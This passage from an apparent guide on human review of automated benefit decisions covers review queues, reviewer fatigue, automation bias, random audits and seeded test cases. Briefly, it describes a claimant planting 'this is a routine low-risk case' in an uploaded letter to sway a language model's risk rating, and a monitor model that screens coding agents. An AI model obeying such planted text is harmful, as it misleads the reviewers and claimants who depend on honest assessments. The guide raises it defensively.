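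Ranking by benefit per minute also disadvantages people with complicated lives. If a self-employed person's claim takes 12 minutes to review instead of six and is otherwise the same, its score halves, and in a busy month it might never reach the front of the queue. The office could reserve a few hours a week for the claims that have waited longest.

### Severity tiers and deadlines

Many organisations sort flags into a few levels of severity instead, which requires no cost estimates. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a rule-based system of this kind at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. It flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 and handled them at three levels:

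| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences largely reflect what the software allowed. A doctor could ignore a reminder, but the software would not issue a prescription flagged at the mandatory level without a revision. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so the figures don't show what would happen if the hospital moved a given flag up a level. Still, 42% of the flags were reminders, and they stopped only 517 prescriptions. An office with a similar result should consider moving such flags out of the queue and into the log.

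Tiers are useful for firm rules, such as reviewing every decision to stop a payment. They don't help a reviewer choose between two claims in the same tier, so the office would still need to rank claims within each tier.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends that ordinary rules assign the risk level and that a language model's assessment be at most an extra input, because the model reads the same untrusted material as the system whose decisions it sorts. A claimant could upload a letter containing "this is a routine low-risk case", and the model might rate the case low-risk as a result.

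Sorting by deadline works well when there is time to review every claim. When there isn't, reviewers work on whatever is due next, even a $20 payment. Deadlines still affect the value of a review, because if a claimant's rent is due on Friday, a correction on Monday may come too late to prevent the harm. A reasonable compromise is to pick the week's 900 claims by expected benefit, then review them in order of deadline.

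### When nobody answers in time

The office needs a rule for claims that nobody reviews. AWS recommends setting a time limit, then escalating to a second reviewer or a manager, and finally applying a safe default, which is usually to block the action.

The hospital in Shanghai chose the opposite default. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription that had triggered a warning, an online pharmacist could review it. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. Of 1,384 such reviews, 295 (21%) timed out. Pharmacists disapproved about a fifth of the prescriptions they responded to, so with more time they might have objected to around 60 of the 295.

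Blocking is the safe choice for an agent that wants to delete files. For a benefits office, it depends on the decision, because a claimant who hears nothing gets no money either. The office could set its defaults like this:

| Decision waiting for review | What happens at the time limit |
|---|---|
| Stop an existing payment | Payments continue, and the claim goes to a supervisor |
| Refuse a new claim | No refusal goes out, and the claim goes to a supervisor |
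| Grant a small sum | The office pays, and the flag stays on the record |
| Grant an unusually large sum | The payment waits, and the claim goes to a supervisor |

Because supervisors also have limited time, the office should count the claims that reach them and set a second time limit, after which it makes a provisional payment to anyone still waiting on a new claim.

The decision record should show that the time limit passed without a review. If the office logs a timeout as an approval, it will later count the timeout as a person agreeing with the system. For low-value claims that the team clearly won't reach, the office can apply the default on the first day, since making the claimant wait has no benefit.

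### Whether reviewers get worse as the queue grows

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer is as accurate on the sixtieth claim of the day as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores what happens without this assumption when agents request approval before actions such as running commands or editing files.

Turan labelled 42 agent actions by hand as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as installing a software package. Language models then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. No people took part, so the figure shows how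 much a role can change a model's judgment, and human reviewers might agree more or less.

Next, Turan modelled a reviewer who tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer:

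| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending everything to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data on people, and says the result follows directly from it. The percentages are therefore no guide to how much a real office should escalate.

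The curve is also very steep. The office's reviewers would each handle 60 claims in a six-hour day. If they followed Turan's curve with *C* = 25 and recovered overnight, they would catch 79% of errors over the whole day but have only a 30% chance of catching an error in the last claim. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), earlier work on the same idea, also simulates its reviewers. Their performance improves as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve with no short-term recovery, although real reviewers can take breaks.

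Fatigue appears less dramatic when measured in people. In *Too Much of the Same*, 226 participants each classified 150 images of galaxies, and their accuracy did not change significantly from the first 50 to the last 50. This is weak evidence against fatigue, since the researchers chose 150 images partly to avoid tiring people.

Hospitals have much longer records because their software has shown doctors alerts for decades. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 1.2 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 clinicians around New York over three and a half years. It tested two explanations of alert fatigue: that clinicians receive too much information to sort through, and that they gradually stop noticing a familiar alert.

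The results mostly favoured the first. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These are comparisons between clinicians, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

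People often dismiss alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit. Alerts cause problems outside prescribing too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors found mainly negative effects, and that staff sometimes switched the alarms off.

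But an override is not necessarily a mistake or a sign of fatigue. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor said they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of common painkillers. In 845 of those overrides, the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The override rate for this alert was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, but it ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, which suggests that the setting mattered more than the age of the alert.

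For the benefits office, these findings support cutting repeated and overlapping flags more than they support a strict daily limit on claims. If a claim triggers four rules, the reviewer should see one flag with four reasons. If a reviewer has already confirmed that a claimant's payslip includes a regular travel allowance, the system shouldn't flag the same allowance every month. AWS recommends keeping such standing approvals narrow, easy to revoke and unavailable for high-risk actions. An approval for one allowance from one employer would fit this advice, but an approval for all payslips would let most of the queue through without review.

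Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A separate review queue avoids this problem because reviewers open it to deal with flags.

### Having a model read first

Another way to protect reviewers' time is to have a second model read everything and pass on only the most serious cases. OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents this way. It reported in 2026 that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of their coding traffic, and that higher-severity cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The uncovered traffic came mostly from custom or local setups.

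With this arrangement, the human workload depends on the number of serious alerts, which can stay small as traffic grows. But the coverage figure measures how much the monitor reads, which is weak evidence of how many problems it catches. The reviewer also sees the case only after the agent has acted, and half an hour may be fast enough to cancel a leaked password but not to save a deleted file.

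The benefits office could use a second model to sort its 1,200 flagged claims. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of the wrong decisions and 80% of the right ones. It would mark 456 claims as probably wrong, including 288 of the 360 errors. Reviewing only those claims would take 46 hours and miss the other 72 errors. If the office reviewed them first and used the remaining time to review 444 of the others, chosen at random, it would miss about 29 errors, compared with 66 when it sorts by confidence. This assumes that the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

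### Whether to show the system's answer

The screen for reviewing a claim can show the system's provisional answer, its confidence, the reason for the flag, or only the documents. The main danger in showing the answer is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated answer even when it is wrong.

In an early experiment on this, Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether an animal was present in 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2021). A model had deferred on all 80. For each photograph, the participant saw the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

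People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the deferral message made people expect a hard image and concentrate more. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when the model was right.

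Whether showing the answer helps therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them. If the gains and losses stayed the same, they would cancel out at an error rate of 37%. The office's system is wrong on 30% of flagged claims, so showing its answer would raise accuracy by about one percentage point. That difference is too small to rely on when the figures come from photographs of animals.

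The benefit of the deferral message may not carry over either, because a reviewer whose whole queue consists of flagged claims learns nothing new from it. In the study, participants saw the message on only some images, and the researchers didn't tell them that the model had deferred on all 80.

A later experiment with clinicians found that the message could do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each condition called for its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. They then treated six more, with half of the clinicians seeing every prediction. For the other half, the system hid the wrong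 predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the system had, or would have, hidden its prediction:

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

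The middle row shows automation bias. Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. That rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or boredom could have contributed.

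Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The conditions with a visible prediction may also have drawn attention away from the others. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age and training.

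The wildlife question had one answer, which the participant either saw or didn't see, whereas the clinicians saw some answers and a gap where another should have been. The office's benefit claims are closer to what the clinicians saw. If the system fills in the claimant's income and household but leaves the lodger's rent blank, a hurried reviewer may treat the blank as zero. The form should therefore require an explicit answer to every question on which the system deferred.

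Withholding some answers can also change how people treat the others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. The AI withheld its advice from one group on two randomly chosen decisions and always advised the other group. On the last two decisions, when both groups got advice, people who rated themselves as experts switched to the AI's choice 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% without abstention to 68.1% with it, though this drop could be due to chance.

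The researchers attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden, because confident people had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinion. Another possible explanation is that some people in the comparison group grew tired of pointless corrections. In place of the two abstentions, they got advice to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked another that was equally good. Either way, the result suggests that experienced reviewers will pay more attention to the system if it doesn't comment on every claim.

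### Confidence figures and the order of the screen

Showing reviewers a confidence figure with an answer, such as "refuse, 62%", has the same effect as showing them the answer alone. Bondi and colleagues found that showing people a model's prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 points when they were unsure and 4.5 points when they were confident. Reviewers will often be unsure about flagged claims, so the system may sway them most on the claims where it is least reliable.

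One way to limit this is to show the reviewer the documents first, record a verdict, and then reveal the system's answer and confidence. If the verdict and the answer differ, the reviewer takes a second look. The first verdict goes into the decision record, so the office can see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the system's answer, and whether the change was for the better. If a second look takes two minutes and happens on a third of the 900 reviewed claims, second looks take ten hours a week, enough time for 100 other reviews. None of these experiments compared this order with showing the answer at the start. The office could try it on a random half of its claims, with some seeded cases in each half.

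Reviewers can become much less accurate on whichever answer dominates the queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when the queue was evenly mixed and 62% when they made up nine tenths of it. Deferral alone can make a queue lopsided. In one set of chest X-rays, a single class made up about 3% of the training images. Three standard methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, but sent between 38% and 48% of that class to the reviewer. *Too Much of the Same* suggests telling reviewers that the queue may be uneven. The benefits office could tell its reviewers that about three in ten flagged decisions turn out to be wrong, and that long runs of the same verdict are normal.

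### Telling the reviewer what to check

Pointing reviewers to evidence may help them more than showing them an answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. The tool directed reviewers to the relevant passages in the case documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they finished 24% to 34% faster. A similar time saving would cut the office's 120 hours of review to between 79 and 91, close to or below its capacity of 90 hours.

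People who don't know what to look for can put in effort and still miss the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors:

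| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. A flag reading "check how refunds affect the total" would have directed participants to that test. The back payment on claim 48213 is similar because a reviewer who checks only the addition will find it correct.

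Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the error in place, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at four or five out of five. After seeing how their first solutions had performed, they fixed 51% of the errors in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The office could still show reviewers how their past decisions turned out, which takes little work once the outcomes are in the records.

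A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If it holds for benefit claims, catching an error will do little to keep a reviewer alert, because the next flagged decision will usually be right, as seven out of ten are.

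Where possible, the software that raised the flag should supply the reason shown on it, such as "the February payslip is 40% higher than January's", because a model's own explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision and may lead the reviewer away from the error. The reviewer should also be able to open the other documents with one click, since the clinicians' results suggest that people may neglect whatever isn't in the system's output.

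Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent some of the extra time fixing the error, but the gap is another reason not to judge reviewers by their speed.

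## Finding false flags and missed errors

Reviewers' verdicts on the 1,200 flagged claims give the benefits office its flag precision but not its recall, because nobody checks the other 8,800.

### Why reviewing flagged claims is not enough

Suppose a supplier offers a second system that flags only 100 claims a week, 60 of them wrong. Its precision is 60%, twice that of the current system, and the reviews take 10 hours instead of 120. But it misses 540 of the 600 errors. An office that compared the two systems only on reviewed claims would probably buy the second one, because the missed errors are in claims nobody reviewed.

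Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose PSA blood test is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors verify only positive results, they overestimate the test's sensitivity, the medical name for recall. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

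Appeals reveal only some of the missed errors. If the system flags 360 errors and misses 240, and 40 of the missed errors come to light on appeal, the office knows of 400 errors. It may then conclude that the system flagged 90% of all errors, when it actually flagged 60%.

No analysis of the flagged claims can solve this problem. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with a simple comparison. Suppose two weeks have identical flagged claims and verdicts, but every unflagged decision is right in the first week and wrong in the second. The office has the same information in both weeks, so any method must give the same upper limit on missed errors. To hold in the second week, that limit has to be 8,800, the total number of unflagged decisions.

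*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar argument about calibration. Without known right answers, neither a second model nor agreement among repeated answers can guarantee a good estimate of how far confidence departs from accuracy. This is a worst-case result, so those signals can still be useful for ranking claims. Medical statisticians have methods to correct for verification bias, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that they fail when the data contain few false negatives.

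### A random audit of 400 claims

The remedy is to review some unflagged claims, drawn by chance. Suppose the office draws 400 and its auditors find 11 wrong decisions, an error rate of 2.75%. Applied to all 8,800 unflagged claims, that implies 242 missed errors. Estimated recall is then

360 / (360 + 242) = 60%

Another 400 claims might have contained 7 errors or 16. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions, gives:

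| | Fewest errors | Best estimate | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among unflagged claims | 1.5% | 2.75% | 4.9% |
| Missed errors a week | 136 | 242 | 427 |
| Recall | 73% | 60% | 46% |

This is enough to reject a supplier's claim of 90% recall, but it can't distinguish a recall of 55% from one of 65%. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. Auditing 1,600 claims would take four times the work, and finding 44 errors among them would narrow the interval for recall to between 53% and 67%.

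The audit of 400 claims takes 40 hours and costs $2,000, and the office recovers up to $550 of that by correcting the 11 errors. It could instead audit 100 claims a week for four weeks to get an average for the month. If reviewers reach only 900 of the 1,200 flagged claims, the office also needs a random sample of the other 300 to estimate how many errors the flags caught.

The auditor has to look beyond the documents the system used. If a payslip doesn't label a back payment, an auditor who reads only that payslip may well approve the wrong refusal. US states audit unemployment insurance claims this way. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, states draw random samples of payments and denials every week, and investigators reconstruct each claim using information from claimants, employers and others. Most states audit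 at least 480 payments a year, plus 150 denials of each of three types. The programme has covered payments since 1988 and denials since 2001, and the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets out how states should complete the 2025 samples.

These audits find errors that appeals alone would miss. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the previous ten years were improper. This may be an undercount, because investigators check only the issue on which the agency based the denial, and in the 2024 figures they had no interview with the claimant in 41% to 56% of denials, depending on the type.

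Reviewing unflagged cases also makes an office less dependent on its flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits in which AI flagged either all or only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect. At 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met an error target fell from 21 to 17 when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 when they also did ordinary reviews.

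### Oversampling risky groups

A simple random audit of 400 would include only about 32 of the 700 unflagged claims from self-employed people, too few to say much about them. The office can draw more from this group, provided it corrects for doing so afterwards:

| | Self-employed | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged claims | 700 | 8,100 | 8,800 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors found | 23 | 4 | 27 |
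| Error rate | 11.5% | 2.0% | |
| Claims that each audited claim represents | 3.5 | 40.5 | |
| Estimated missed errors | 80.5 | 162 | 242.5 |

Without the weights, 27 errors in 400 would suggest 594 missed errors, more than twice the true number.

This equal split gives a much better estimate for self-employed people but a slightly worse one for the whole office, because each of the four errors in the larger group now counts for 40.5 claims. If the overall figure matters most, the office can use Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to

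*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the group's size and *p* its error rate. Here that means about 66 self-employed claims and 334 others. The gain over a simple random sample is modest, about 6% off the margin of error. The formula also needs a rough error rate for each group, which a small pilot can supply.

A pilot can also show whether further checks should focus on flagged or unflagged cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of labels that a Qwen model had assigned to LinkedIn data. The first 350 checks found 62 misses and 8 false positives, which implied about 22 misses for every false positive in the full data. Under the paper's rule, the next round of checks therefore went to unflagged cases. After a location-based rule was added, the ratio fell to 2.7, and the next round covered both flagged and unflagged cases.

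Weighted results can also show where errors are concentrated. O’Rourke reproduces national figures for 2023 on denials for insufficient earnings, divided by whether the state had recalculated the claimant's earnings before the audit:

| What the state had done | Audited | Share of all such denials | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalculation | 4,611 | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Recalculation that considered a different period of earnings | 2,259 | 25.1% | 12.0% |
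| Recalculation that did not | 582 | 7.2% | 56.1% |

Including a few other cases, the weighted average is 11.3%. The cases in the last row make up 7% of denials but about 36% of improper denials, so a state with little time should review those cases first.

### Rare and grave errors

Some errors, such as refusing a claimant who is about to be evicted, are so harmful that even a few a week would be unacceptable. If an audit of 400 unflagged claims finds no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 66 claims a week. This figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 95% confidence at about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no error.

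To show that the rate is below *ε* with 95% confidence, the office needs at least

*n* = ln(20) / ln(1 / (1 − *ε*))

cases without a single error. For a limit of one in 1,000, that is 2,995 claims and 300 hours of work. Smarter sampling has limited scope to reduce this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of checks that applies even to an audit that picks each claim in light of the previous results. The minimum is proportional to the size of the pool divided by the number of errors the audit must rule out. For an audit that gives the right answer at least 95% of the time, ruling out nine or more grave errors in one week's 8,800 unflagged claims takes at least 880 checks on average, even when there are none to find. A simple random audit would need about 2,490.

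The office could pool several months of audits, but the system may change in the meantime. Wang suggests dividing the tolerated error by the rate of drift to find how long an audit stays valid. If the office can tolerate a shift of two percentage points in calibration and the system drifts by half a point a month, an audit stays valid for four months.

A better approach is to narrow the review to unflagged claims that could produce a grave error. If 150 unflagged claims a week include an eviction notice, staff can review all of them in 15 hours, so they don't need to estimate the rate of missed errors. This works only if the office can identify in advance which claims carry that risk.

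### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

All these figures depend on reviewers and auditors recognising errors. Their own assessments of how well they do this are unreliable. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, remained as confident after seeing the results of their earlier work as before.

The office can instead put seeded cases in the normal queue. Suppose it plants 50 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, so *m*, the share of errors that reviewers miss, is 0.2. The 95% interval for the catch rate is about 67% to 89%, so reviewers would catch between about 241 and 320 of the 360 errors in the weekly queue.

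That wide range hardly affects the flag threshold, which would stay between 85% and 89% if reviewers never overturned a correct decision. To test whether they do, the office should also plant correct decisions. If reviewers missed a fifth of the errors and overturned five of 50 correct decisions, the best threshold would fall to 78%. Fifty cases are too few to compare three reviewers individually, since each would see only about 17.

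Seeded cases need to look ordinary. Old claims with settled outcomes are a good source, once staff have changed the names and dates. The decision record should mark each seeded case so that nobody pays it or counts it in the system's precision.

#### Why auditors miss rare errors

An auditor will find an error in about one in 36 unflagged claims, whereas a reviewer will find one in about a third of flagged claims. Experiments on visual search suggest that the rarity of errors in unflagged claims makes them harder for the auditor to spot. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

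Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was none, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional searchers showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Looking for a gun in an X-ray is also only loosely similar to checking a benefit claim.

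If the effect carries over, the random audit undercounts errors. Auditors who catch only 70% of errors would find 11 when there were about 16. That implies 346 missed errors a week and a recall of 51% instead of 60%. The office should therefore plant known errors in the audit queue to measure the catch rate there, instead of reusing the rate from flagged claims. Auditors who wrongly overturned 1% of correct decisions would also add about four false errors to the 11, so a second person should confirm each error the audit finds.

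#### Planted images in baggage screening

Airports have used seeded cases for years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns that it was a test straight after responding. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images.

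That figure may overstate how well the screeners perform. When 51 of them rated 600 planted images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A benefits office could make a similar mistake if it changed one figure on a payslip to create a test case but left the total as it was. Reviewers would notice that the total was wrong but might still miss a real back payment.

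Planted cases may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on 10% of screens. Adding 50 test screens, each with a T and followed by feedback, helped students find more of the ordinary Ts without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared on the test screens. If every planted claim contained a back payment, reviewers might get better only at finding back payments.

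The evidence that seeded cases make reviewers more vigilant is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The office has good reason to use seeded cases for measurement, but should not rely on them to increase vigilance.

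Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target". Summaries after a block of images showed no such effect, although the data on summaries came from only one publication. For people who audit unflagged claims, a monthly summary therefore seems safer than a message after each claim confirming that nothing was wrong.

Seeding helps little if nobody collects the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that airports had not submitted complete results from planted images to the national database, which limited how far the data could be used to improve training.

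### Cases with no agreed answer

Calculating precision, recall and catch rates requires someone who can say which decisions are wrong. An employer can settle a factual question, such as whether a payslip includes a back payment, but whether a lodger's rent counts as income may depend on how the reviewer reads an unclear rule.

To find out how often this matters, the office can have two reviewers judge the same claims without seeing each other's verdicts. For 200 flagged claims, the result might be:

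| | Second reviewer: decision wrong | Second reviewer: decision right |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: decision wrong | 45 | 15 |
| First reviewer: decision right | 15 | 125 |

They agree on 170 claims, or 85%. But each calls 30% of the decisions wrong, so two people who guessed at those rates would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

*κ* = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64

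Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the decisions are right. In a random audit, two auditors who each approve 97% of decisions would agree 94% of the time by chance, so a handful of claims could change kappa a lot. The office should report the raw table as well as kappa.

The disagreements also make the precision of the flags uncertain. Both reviewers call 45 of the 200 flagged decisions wrong, and only one reviewer calls another 30 wrong, so precision lies between 22.5% and 37.5%. A third person can adjudicate those 30, ideally without knowing who gave which verdict. If half of them are found wrong, precision is 30%. The office should keep all three verdicts, because the adjudicated figure alone doesn't show how much it depends on judgment.

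A system's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whose judgment it is scored against. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers of agent actions, the cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well with each other, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either, at 0.42 and 0.47. Turan scored the system against his own labels, which matched the majority of the three reviewers only 74% of the time.

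Reviewers can agree with each other often and still be wrong. Two reviewers who saw the system's provisional refusal may agree because they both followed it, and two reviewers with the same mistaken training will make the same error. Seeded cases can reveal these shared errors, but only for questions with a settled answer.

### Diagnosing the cause of bad flags

Suppose the audits show that recall has fallen since the spring. Leaving aside deliberate distortion, four common causes leave different patterns in the decision records:

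| Cause | Pattern in the records | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | At a given confidence, decisions are wrong more often than the figure implies, with no clear starting date | Rescale the confidence for each type of claim |
| Changed inputs | Errors start on a certain date and cluster on one form, employer or scheme, while the model version stays the same | Correct how the system reads the new input, and flag all such claims until then |
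| Ambiguous policy | Reviewers split on one type of claim, and appeals go both ways | Issue a written ruling and review the affected claims again |
| Threshold left over from an older model | The number of flags jumps on the day the model version changes, while the claims stay the same | Set a new threshold using outcomes from the new model |

Calibration takes the longest to check. If the AI is well calibrated, about 7.5% of the decisions it makes with 90% to 95% confidence should be wrong. If the office audits 100 of these decisions and finds 15 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 9% to 23%, which points to overconfidence. Wang shows that if the sample is smaller than roughly one divided by the error rate, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate. For the unflagged claims as a whole, that threshold is about 37 audited claims. If errors are as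 common at 99% confidence as at 91%, the confidence scores rank decisions poorly. Rescaling the scores won't fix this, so the office needs a different signal.

An outdated threshold can easily look like an improvement. Suppose a new model reports higher confidence and flags only 700 claims a week, of which 250 are wrong. If it still makes 600 errors in total, precision has risen from 30% to 36%, but recall has fallen from 60% to 42%. A manager who sees only the reviewed claims will notice the higher precision and shorter queue but not the drop in recall.

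The inputs and the model can both change in the same month. To separate the two effects, engineers can run stored claims from before the change through the current system. If the old claims now get different flags, the model, prompt or threshold caused the difference. If they get the same flags, the new claims probably differ from the old ones.

Such patterns are much easier to find if the auditor records a cause for each error. The US unemployment audits record the cause, who was responsible and at what point the error was detected. O'Rourke uses these codes to compare two states whose rates of improper denial for insufficient earnings were far above the national 11%. In Georgia, where the rate was 35%, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in such denials. In California, where it was 26%, nearly three quarters of the errors came from mishandling the rule that lets claimants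 use a different period of earnings. Not every error made a denial improper, and each state's sample had fewer than 150 cases. Still, Georgia clearly needs better wage data, whereas California should also look at its procedures.

After engineers change the flags, the office needs a new random sample of claims to test them. If auditors find that the system misses errors on lodgers' rent and engineers add a flag for such claims, recall on the audited claims will rise because the engineers designed the flag around them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees therefore require the office to certify the improved flags on different claims from those it used to improve them.

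## Detecting flags that are distorted on purpose

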